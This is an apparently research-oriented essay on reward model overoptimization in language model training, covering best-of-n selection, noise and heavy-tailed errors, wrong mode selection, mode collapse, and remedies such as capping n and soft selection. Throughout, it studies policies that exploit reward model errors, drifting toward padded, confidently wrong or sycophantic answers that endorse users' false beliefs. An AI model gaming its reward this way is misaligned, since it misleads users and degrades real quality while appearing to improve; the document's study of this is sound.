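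Aouad and colleagues showed that the limit is nearly attainable by using all M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers. This ranks the whole set, and the policy can then pick the top suitable answer within its KL budget. Since log √M is half of log M, the method's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when the budgets are large. Noisy labels lower the guaranteed gain but leave the growth rate unchanged, because a good answer still wins most of its comparisons.

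Under this law, data has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling the data from there adds less than 3%.

Aouad and colleagues labelled pairs of answers with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of those labels. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and ran best-of-n at many values of n. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n, and fitted curves to these peaks. They repeated this with an approximation to the exact solution of KL-penalized training, reweighting the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy reward.

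With noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. When the gold model's preferences were random, so that about a third of the labels changed, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, while log M came much closer. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with noiseless labels, against 99.2% for √(log M), and fitted slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage when the labels were noiseless.

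In these data, gains grow very slowly with the number of comparisons, but the exact form of the relationship is less certain. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts instead of the number of comparisons. Nobody trained a policy in these experiments, and the labels came from a model instead of people.

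More importantly for the causes of overoptimization, the law describes the height of the peak, not the fall after it. The method in the proof uses the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons. For that ideal proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected gold reward, so there is no gap to exploit. A real reward model falls short of the ideal, and the law doesn't describe how. More comparisons could raise the peak by averaging out random errors, correcting a misjudgment about a whole kind of answer, or covering answers that were missing before.

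### Why a fitted curve does not identify causes

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced overoptimization in a problem small enough to make its cause easy to see. The problem has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the good answer with one bad answer 1,000 times, but with the other bad answer only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison favors the bad answer with probability 0.27. When it does, the usual training loss keeps falling as the reward model scores that bad answer further above the good one. With no bound on the scores, the error grows without limit, and a strongly optimized policy always chooses that bad answer.

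Zhu and colleagues' remedy gradually replaces each label with a mixture of the old label and the reward model's own prediction. The scores for frequently compared pairs quickly move toward their true values, while the labels of rare pairs drift toward 50% before they can distort the scores much. In tests with neural networks, gold reward kept rising with this method but fell within a few thousand steps under ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues called the loss's failure on rarely compared answers the root cause of overoptimization, but conceded that bias in the preference data might also contribute. Their experiments show that this failure is enough to cause overoptimization, but not that it explains the drops in gold reward in other studies.

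For best-of-n, there is an exact reason why the curve can't settle the matter. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy reward. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the identity

average gold reward of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du

This formula depends on the reward model's errors only through Q, so two reward models with the same Q produce the same gold curve at every n, whatever caused their errors.

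Suppose a reward model ranks 98% of answers perfectly, and the gold rewards of those answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It scores the other 2% above all of these, although their average gold reward is only 0.5. The chance that n draws include none of the overrated answers is 0.98^n, and in that case best-of-n returns an answer with an average gold reward of n/(n+1). Otherwise the average is 0.5. The overall average gold reward therefore rises from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.83 at n = 10, then falls to 0.63 at n = 64 and 0.50 at n = 256.

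The overrated 2% could be ordinary answers whose scores contain large random errors, which would make this within-mode exploitation. They could be flattering replies that annotators liked too much, which would make it wrong mode selection. Or they could be answers in a format that no annotator saw, which would make it out-of-distribution reward error. Any mixture of these would also produce the same curve, and if the scores match, the same proxy curve. But the remedies differ. Averaging several reward models could shrink random errors but would not correct an overrating of flattery that all of them had learned from the same annotators.

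Experiments have produced the same rise and fall in true reward in different ways. Khalaf and colleagues produced it by taking a proxy that matched the true reward and reversing the relationship between the two among the highest-scoring answers. They also found it with small reward models trained on comparisons, a quarter of which were mislabeled.

The number of turns in the curve also depends on Q. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that a best-of-n curve turns at most once, but this is too strong because the theorem allows any bounded true reward. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the curve turns no more often than Q does. For example, Q could be 0 for the bottom half of scores, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 up to the 99th and 1 above that. Gold reward then climbs to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25 and passes 0.9 by n = 300. An experiment that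 stopped at n = 25 would show the rise and fall typical of overoptimization and miss the later recovery.

A curve that only rises does not rule out a flaw that much stronger optimization could exploit. If a flaw affects one answer in 100,000, best-of-1,000 sampling has about a 1% chance of drawing such an answer, so the flaw can hardly change the measured average.

A test by Gui and colleagues shows that the cause of a real decline is easy to misjudge. They had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model received both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as n, the number of answers it chose from, grew. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. There was no clear decline when they hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, or when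 they paired answers with the wrong questions. So the missing question alone can't explain the fall, even though it seems the obvious cause. The change in conversation format may have contributed.

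## Exploiting errors among similar answers

Suppose every answer to a prompt is of the same kind, such as a short factual explanation, and the reward model's scores for that kind are accurate on average. Individual scores still contain errors. One explanation may score a little too high because of a turn of phrase, and another a little too low. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, and that score is probably high partly because the answer is good and partly because of a large positive error.

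This is the simplest form of within-mode exploitation. In auctions, economists call the effect the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually too high. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, traces the winner's curse and part of best-of-n overoptimization to the same mechanism.

"Noise" here means error in a reward model's scores that varies from answer to answer in a way unrelated to quality. The model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so scoring it twice won't reveal or remove the error.

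### How much of the gain is real

Write the proxy reward as r̂ = r + e, where quality r and error e are independent, normally distributed and have mean zero. Among answers with a given score, the average quality is

E[r | r̂] = r̂ · Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(e))

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of r from r̂. That slope equals the covariance of r and r̂, which is Var(r), divided by the variance of r̂, which is Var(r) + Var(e). Best-of-n chooses by score alone, so the same fraction applies to the answer it returns:

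gold gain = proxy gain · Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(e))

Gao and colleagues proved this for normally distributed quality and noise. They also showed that it holds approximately for noise with any distribution, as long as the noise stays within a narrow range.

If both variances are 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 64 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.34 on average, so best-of-64 raises proxy reward by 1.41 × 2.34 = 3.31. Half of that increase is real, so gold reward rises by 1.66. A perfect reward model would raise gold reward by 2.34.

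| n | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold gain with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Gold reward falls further behind proxy reward but never declines, so in this case the growing gap is no reason to stop. A developer who reacted to it by going back from n = 64 to n = 4 would lose more than half of the real improvement.

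The share of the reward gain that reflects better quality is usually smaller among similar answers, because their quality varies less. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across all answers to a prompt but only 0.25 among answers of one kind, while the error variance is 1 in both cases. That share is then 50% when best-of-n chooses among all the answers but only 20% when it chooses among answers of one kind. A reward model can therefore do well on test pairs that compare a good kind of answer with a bad kind, even if the differences between its scores for similar answers are mostly error.

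Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, checked the same formula on a related problem. Their language models rewrote their own instructions, tested the new versions on a small set of questions and kept the best one. The error in the scores came from which questions happened to be in the set. Hu and Tang split a larger set of questions in two, chose the winner on one part and measured it on the other. Across nine settings, the formula's prediction of how much of the winner's advantage was real was off by 6.4 percentage points on average. When the winner was chosen on only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage was real.

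The formula was least accurate where a few rewrites were disastrous, because the true effects then had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Replacing the normal distribution with the observed one cut the average difference to 0.034. These results support the mathematics of selection, but the luck of which questions were sampled is much closer to independent noise than a reward model's errors are likely to be.

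### When selection on errors lowers quality

For gold reward to decline, something in the simple model has to change. The gold reward of best-of-n depends on Q(u), the average gold reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy reward, and it can turn down only if Q does. Gui and colleagues derived a second formula, which gives the value of one more sample:

gain from n to n + 1 = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

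An extra sample changes the result only if it beats the best answer so far. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n answers all lie below percentile u and the new one lies above it, in which case the change in Q at u is added to the result. The weight is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), so the value of the hundredth sample depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile. If Q has a single peak, the average gold reward also has at most one peak, so a developer can safely stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps.

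Whether Q turns down depends on what a very high score implies about an answer. Such a score can come from a good answer with a moderate error or a poor answer with a larger one. Suppose half of the answers are correct (r = 1) and half are wrong (r = 0). The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for three error distributions with a scale of 1.

| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
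|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under a normal distribution, large errors quickly become rare. An error of 4 is about 33 times less likely than an error of 3, so a score of 4 is strong evidence that the answer is correct. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so adding one unit to an error makes it 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is. The evidence therefore stops getting stronger as the score rises, and Q levels off. Student-t errors have heavy tails. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 provides almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

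Gui and colleagues proved the general result for errors that are independent of quality, when quality has upper and lower limits. As n grows, the expected quality of the best-of-n answer approaches the maximum under normal errors and a plateau under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the prior mean, which is the average quality of a randomly chosen answer. In the Student-t example, the best n is 11, and further samples slowly undo the improvement.

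Luck among ordinary answers can produce the rise and fall of overoptimization when the errors have tails so heavy that an extreme score stops being good evidence of quality. This can happen without a new kind of answer or a gap in the training data. If the heavy-tailed errors are independent of quality, best-of-n returns to the level of random choice as n grows, but doesn't fall below it. If errors vary more among bad answers than among good ones, though, even normally distributed errors can push best-of-n below random choice.

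In principle, developers can find out which case they are in by taking answers known to be wrong and plotting, for each score s, the logarithm of the share that score above s. A line that keeps getting steeper suggests normal-like errors, a straight line suggests a plateau, and a line that flattens out suggests heavy tails. But this requires many labelled answers with extreme scores, which are rare by definition.

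Heavy-tailed errors can also be too rare to notice. Even if only a tiny share of answers receives them and the rest receive normal errors, the quality of the answer best-of-n picks must eventually return to the average as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that no curve measured up to a finite n can rule out a later decline.

### What happened in simulations and with real reward models

The simulations matched the theory. Gui and colleagues generated answers whose quality was spread evenly over a fixed range, added one of nine types of error, and varied the correlation between proxy and gold reward from 0.5 to 0.95. They ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on 20,000 sets of answers for each of the 54 combinations of error type and correlation. Gold reward clearly declined in 24 of them, exactly those with the four heaviest-tailed error types (Student-t with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom). Neither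 normal nor Laplace errors caused a decline.

A higher correlation delayed the decline in gold reward and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, gold reward peaked at n = 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and at n = 32 when it was 0.95. The loss after the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of gold reward. A developer who improves a reward model's overall accuracy may therefore still see gold reward decline, but at a larger n.

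In a more realistic setting, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, leaving the labels correct in one version and adding random noise to 25% of them in another. They then applied best-of-n to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Gold reward sometimes declined even with correct labels, but it declined more with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. This is fairly direct evidence that label noise can cause overoptimization.

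This is weaker evidence that the noise remains random after training. In some runs, gold reward fell from the first extra sample, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. Independent noise with a single-peaked distribution doesn't produce an immediate decline. A neural network trained on random mistakes may well learn some of them as consistent preferences for one kind of answer over another.

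Declines were rare with established reward models. Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models. Its five tasks cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. They scored the answers with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32. It was negative in six combinations, all in programming.

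Their mathematics experiment gave a similar result. With the question visible, none of the eight curves (four other reward models on two sets of problems) showed a statistically clear decline. To check that the method could detect a bad reward model, Gui and colleagues also tried a crude rule in PPE that scores answers by length. It had a negative tail excess on all five tasks.

The six programming failures do not look like within-mode exploitation:

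| Reward model | Correct program ranked above wrong one | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Independent noise can't make a ranking worse than a coin toss. Yet four of these reward models preferred wrong programs more often than correct ones, and for all four, any selection lowered accuracy. The negative tail excess in the other two also suggests that their errors aren't just independent noise, because with independent, single-peaked noise, the highest-scoring answers would be at least as accurate as the average.

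Other details also suggest a systematic misjudgment. The highest-scoring wrong programs were more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a description of what the function does, and accompanying explanatory text. The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess was +13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models, the sign of the tail excess also changed with the language model that wrote the programs. These patterns fit a reward model that overrates certain kinds of program better than one that makes random errors, though they don't prove that polish caused the high scores.

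The evidence that noise causes a shortfall is therefore stronger than the evidence that it causes a decline. The shortfall, where gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, follows from almost any independent error. The decline requires heavy tails. Simulations reliably produce it, but these public data contain no clear example. They include only 32 answers per prompt, though, so they couldn't reveal a decline that begins at n = 1,000.

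### Reducing the noise

A more accurate reward model is the only remedy that helps whether Q rises or falls at the top. In the worked example, cutting the error variance from 1 to 0.25 raises the gold gain of best-of-64 from 1.66 to 2.09, close to the 2.34 of a perfect reward model. It also reduces the expected error of the chosen answer from 1.66 to 0.52.

More comparisons and larger reward models both reduce these errors to some extent. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. Their results weakly supported this. If they are right, developers can improve robustness with more data or a larger model, whichever costs less. Averaging several reward models can also help, but it removes only the errors they don't share.

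In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang measured the effect of reducing noise. When their models chose between instructions using 16 questions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set reliably made the reported score more accurate, but it improved real accuracy on a task of classifying questions and not on school mathematics.

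A simpler correction is to multiply the winner's apparent advantage by the estimated reliability. In one analysis with 16 questions, this reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 points to 0.6. If the same factor applies to every candidate's advantage over the average, the correction makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

More cautious selection didn't help much either. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new instruction, including statistical tests and a second round of confirmation. None beat simply keeping whatever scored better over whole runs. The noise model predicts roughly this result for choosing among candidates, because when a higher score still means higher expected quality, stricter rules reject some real improvements.

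### Capping n

Limiting n makes sense only when Q declines near the top. Gui and colleagues tested setting a separate cap on n for each task and reward model. They split the prompts in half and calculated the tail excess on the first half. If the excess was negative, they chose the n between 1 and 32 with the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They measured the result on the second half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

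Across all 65 combinations, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over best-of-32. Nearly all of this gain came from the six programming combinations, which improved by an average of 9.2 points. Four of those six improvements remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

But in the table of failures, more than 80% of the total improvement in the six cases came from the four reward models whose best n was 1. For those four, the cap amounts to not using the reward model. The cap identified reward models that were unfit for the task, but it wasn't tested much on the problem it suits best, a useful reward model that becomes unreliable only among its highest scores.

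The procedure needs a set of answers with known correctness for each task and for each language model that will write the answers, because the failures differed so much between these models. It also offers no protection beyond the largest n in that set. A simpler measure, the ordinary share of correctly ranked pairs, would have worked almost as well. It ranked a case where the cap would help above one where it would not 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the tail excess. The tail excess has the practical advantage of relating to a particular range of n.

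Proxy scores alone don't show whether the answers are good. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, ranked the cases correctly only 36% of the time, worse than guessing.

### Softer selection

Another approach, soft best-of-n, keeps n large but doesn't always return the top-scoring answer. It picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r̂/λ). The value of λ is hard to choose. A small λ makes the method nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n, and a large λ makes it nearly a uniform random choice.

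Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm called HedgeTune for this. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and searches for the setting at which slightly more selection pressure no longer changes average gold reward. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which the covariance between gold reward and proxy percentile, under the rule's own selection probabilities, is zero on average. Higher proxy scores go with higher quality up to that point and with lower quality past it.

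HedgeTune can also set n for ordinary best-of-n, or the average number of samples for best-of-Poisson, a variant in which n is random. If proxy scores are evenly spread, the variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for a given proxy reward. Developers can therefore adjust its single setting to imitate different strengths of KL-penalized training without training a model.

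In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single online post and reversed the ranking of the best 5%, leaving the rest correct. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. With the small trained reward models, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n with the best n, and stayed there as n grew. When any selection was harmful, the best λ made the choice random.

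The main drawback is the need for gold scores, which could come from a stronger language model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Developers need these scores only once, but the quality of the setting depends on that sample. HedgeTune also searches for a single turning point, so it could choose a poor setting if the curve has several. On PPE, Gui and colleagues tuned a similar soft rule on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. It improved accuracy by 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points in the six bad cases, almost the same as the cap, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer either method.

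In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) proposed a rule that needs no gold scores and adapts to each prompt. It rescales proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then measures how tightly the highest scores cluster near the maximum. If scores near the maximum are rare, it weights answers exponentially, as soft best-of-n does. If they are common, it shifts toward weights that grow only linearly with the score. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.8 times as likely under linear ones.

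Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Ordinary and soft best-of-n typically gained accuracy at first and then lost it, while a purely linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the later decline. The frequent declines contrast with Gui and colleagues' results on mathematics, perhaps because Hsu and colleagues used different reward models and tested a larger n.

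In Best-of-Tails, "heavy tails" refers to the proxy scores, but the theory of Gui and colleagues concerns the errors in those scores. The weak point is inferring the errors from the scores. Many scores near the maximum could mean that the reward model is overrating poor answers, or that the prompt is easy and most answers are good. Score spread failed to predict trouble on PPE, which is a reason for caution, although spread is a different statistic from the one Best-of-Tails uses. Nobody has compared the two methods directly on the PPE data, because Best-of-Tails requires scores with a fixed maximum and the PPE scores have none.

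Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers, and that the formula that turns it into a selection rule is a heuristic. They add that the estimate can go wrong when the scores form several clusters. This is likely when a prompt attracts several kinds of answer, each with its own typical score.

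## Choosing the wrong kind of answer

Most prompts can be answered in several ways. If a user asks whether a business plan is sound, a language model might criticize it frankly, praise it or ask for more detail. A reward model may correctly rank answers within each kind but still score praise too high relative to criticism. Training then makes praise more likely and criticism less likely, which is wrong mode selection. This can happen even if no individual answer is scored unusually high by chance, because every answer of the overrated kind has the same advantage.

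### How a small error between kinds grows

Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/λ). Adding this up over all the answers in a mode m gives the share of the whole mode:

π(m) ∝ π_ref(m)·E_ref[exp(r̂/λ) | m]

The second factor is the average of exp(r̂/λ) over the reference policy's answers of that kind. If their proxy scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ_m and standard deviation s_m, this becomes

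π(m) ∝ π_ref(m)·exp(μ_m/λ + s_m²/(2λ²))

The effect of the mean is easiest to see when scores don't vary within a mode. Suppose mode A makes up 90% of the reference policy's answers and has gold and proxy rewards of 1.0. Mode B makes up the other 10% and has a gold reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1.3. After training, the odds of B against A are (0.1/0.9)·exp(0.3/λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Share of mode B | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
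|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.04 | 0.87 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 1.07 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.29 | 0.02 | 2.15 |

Gold reward falls from the start, without the initial rise of the textbook curve. At λ = 0.1, proxy reward rises by only 0.18 while gold reward falls by 0.59. Best-of-n does the same damage because it returns a B answer whenever any of the n draws is a B. That happens 34% of the time at n = 4 and 81% at n = 16.

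Switching completely to B can produce only a small KL divergence. B has probability 0.1 under the reference policy, so if the answers within B keep their relative probabilities, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, which is less than that of best-of-64. A KL limit that looks tight can therefore allow a complete change in the kind of answer, provided the reference policy already produces that kind fairly often.

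The error's effect depends on whether it changes the order of the modes. If the reward model scored B at 0.9, it would still overrate B by 0.9, but training at λ = 0.1 would shrink B from 10% to 4% and raise gold reward to 0.96. If the score were 0.4 higher, at 1.3, the same training would cause a collapse instead.

### When the spread matters more than the average

Now suppose the two modes have the same mean proxy score, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. At λ = 0.1, the spread term s²/(2λ²) is 0.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The odds of B grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the difference in spread alone raises B's share of the output from 10% to 86%. If the reward model scored B 0.2 lower than A on average, B's share would still rise to 45%.

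The formula divides the mean score by λ and the variance by λ². Weak optimization (large λ) therefore mostly favors modes with high average scores, but as optimization gets stronger, it increasingly favors modes with widely spread scores. At λ = 0.3, B's wider spread raises its share only to 15%.

The formula exaggerates what real training can achieve. At λ = 0.1, the B answers with most of the weight score about three standard deviations above B's mean. Only about one B answer in 740 scores that high, so a training run has to sample many answers to find them. At λ = 0.03, they would score ten standard deviations above the mean, and no run would ever sample one.

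Gui and colleagues proved a related result, "scale beats shift", for best-of-n. They assumed normally distributed errors whose standard deviation σ(r) depends on the answer's quality r. As n grows, the quality of the chosen answer approaches the level at which errors vary most. If errors vary most among bad answers, best-of-n ends up worse than picking an answer at random.

The proof compares how likely answers of different quality r are to get a very high score s. The log-probability of that score at quality r contains the terms −s²/(2σ(r)²) and s·r/σ(r)², where σ(r) is the spread of the errors at that quality. For large s, the first term dominates, and it depends on quality only through σ(r). When the spread is the same at every quality, so is the first term, and the second term makes the high score more likely for better answers.

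For example, suppose half the answers are correct, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are wrong, with scores averaging 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A correct answer outscores a wrong one 81% of the time, which is respectable for a reward model. But an answer that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being correct, one that scores 3 has a 6% chance, and one that scores 4 has less than a 0.01% chance.

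Gui and colleagues tested the proposition in 12 simulations with up to n = 512 samples. In six of them, errors varied more among good answers, and gold reward was always highest at n = 512. In the other six, errors varied more among bad answers, and gold reward clearly declined in four. In those four, the correlation between proxy and gold reward ranged from 0.5 to 0.8, and gold reward peaked between n = 4 and n = 32. The remaining two had higher correlations and showed no clear decline by n = 512.

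In the worst case, gold reward fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak. No answer in the simulation was more than 1.73 standard deviations better than average, so best-of-n must have ended up doing worse than choosing at random. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, and gold reward still fell 0.60 standard deviations after n = 32.

Every answer in these simulations came from the same distribution, so even a fall below the starting level does not prove out-of-distribution reward error. It is less clear how often real reward models score bad answers more noisily than good ones. They plausibly do, because answers can be bad in many different ways, but the programming failures in the public data aren't a good test, since the average scores there were already misleading.

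### Losing variety is a different problem

Training can also concentrate on one kind of answer when the reward contains no error at all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, traced this to the objective itself. Taking the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the exact solution removes the normalizing constant:

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))/λ

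With a penalty weight of λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by more than 10⁴³. A perfectly trained policy would produce almost only the top-scoring answers. If two answers have equal rewards, their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference policy for every λ, so lowering λ doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

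A model can lose variety even among answers that earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

One explanation is that a real model can't match the exact solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) compares two imperfect policies in a toy problem with three valid answers. The first gives valid answers 93% of the time and keeps their original proportions. The second gives valid answers 98% of the time, but 88% of its output is one answer. When the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because validity then counts for more than variety.

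Training without a KL penalty adds another pressure, toward answers that are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) showed that the update to an answer is multiplied by the answer's current probability. So as long as worse answers remain, the more common of two equally good answers gains probability faster. On a grid with four equally good targets, a standard algorithm ended mostly at one of them. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred led the algorithm to reach all four.

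The decomposition into between-mode and within-mode parts distinguishes lost variety from wrong mode selection. If every mode has the same average gold reward, moving probability between modes adds nothing to the between-mode part, because the probability some modes gain equals the probability others lose. A policy can lose nearly all its variety this way without losing any gold reward. Wrong mode selection can also increase variety. In the first example, B's share passes 50% at λ = 0.137. The output is as evenly mixed as possible at that point, but gold reward has dropped from 0.90 to 0.50.

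The two problems therefore need different remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues take the answers above a quality threshold and raise the reward of the rarer ones so that all of them are equally probable in the exact solution. On creative prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way gave 3.88 distinct answers per prompt on average, slightly fewer than 4.01 before training. It gave 4.14 and 4.62 when trained with the two versions of the correction. The score from a second reward model, not used in training, rose from 1.28 to 1.45 and 1.60.

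But this correction relies on the proxy to identify the good answers. If A and B were single answers and both cleared the threshold, each would get 50% for any λ. Gold reward would then be 0.50, which is higher than with ordinary training at λ = 0.1 but lower than with ordinary training at λ = 0.3 or with no training.

Losing variety may eventually reduce accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under five training methods, two of which penalized distance from a reference policy. Huang and colleagues argue that training concentrates on one solution strategy, while a varied set of problems needs several. They also prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by enough relative to λ, nearly all the probability goes to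 the best one.

Their remedy was to suggest several strategies for each training problem and balance how fast the model learned them. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points in one family and 11.5 in the other. The extra suggestions could help on their own, so these gains don't prove that lost variety caused the drops. Still, the reward in these runs came from checking answers, so accuracy can fall late in training without a learned proxy misjudging one kind of answer against another.

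### Length, tone and agreement

Real reward models sometimes favor the wrong kind of answer, and length is the best-studied example. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts a finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over a model trained only to follow instructions. Much of the apparent gain in quality therefore came from longer answers.

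Length is a continuous trait, but the same mathematics applies. Suppose a reward model adds b points per word, and the reference policy's answer lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation s. If nothing else in the score depends on length, KL-penalized training lengthens the average answer by b·s²/λ words. With a bonus of 0.1 points per 100 words, a standard deviation of 100 words and λ = 0.1, the average answer grows by 100 words.

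The growth can be much larger. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments).

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a test for length bias has to hold quality fixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this by collecting three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The oldest of their five reward models did no better than chance at choosing between the correct and wrong answers of similar length, but it usually picked the padded correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length,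 had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

Tone caused similar errors. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer with a hedge. Their scores also correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's style. This correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

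Sycophancy is an error in the choice of stance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals that belief. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for it by adding a user's suggested answer to questions that each model could already answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. If agreement has the higher average score on such prompts, the formula for mode shares implies that training will make even a policy that rarely flatters do so more often. But Fein and colleagues tested only the reward models, so they did not measure how much of the bias a trained policy picks up.

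### Comparing and calibrating kinds of answer

Errors between modes can go unnoticed because the usual training loss depends only on the score differences between the answers that annotators compared. If annotators only compare praise with praise and criticism with criticism, raising the score of every piece of praise by 5 points doesn't change the loss. The score gap between praise and criticism then depends on how the network happens to generalize.

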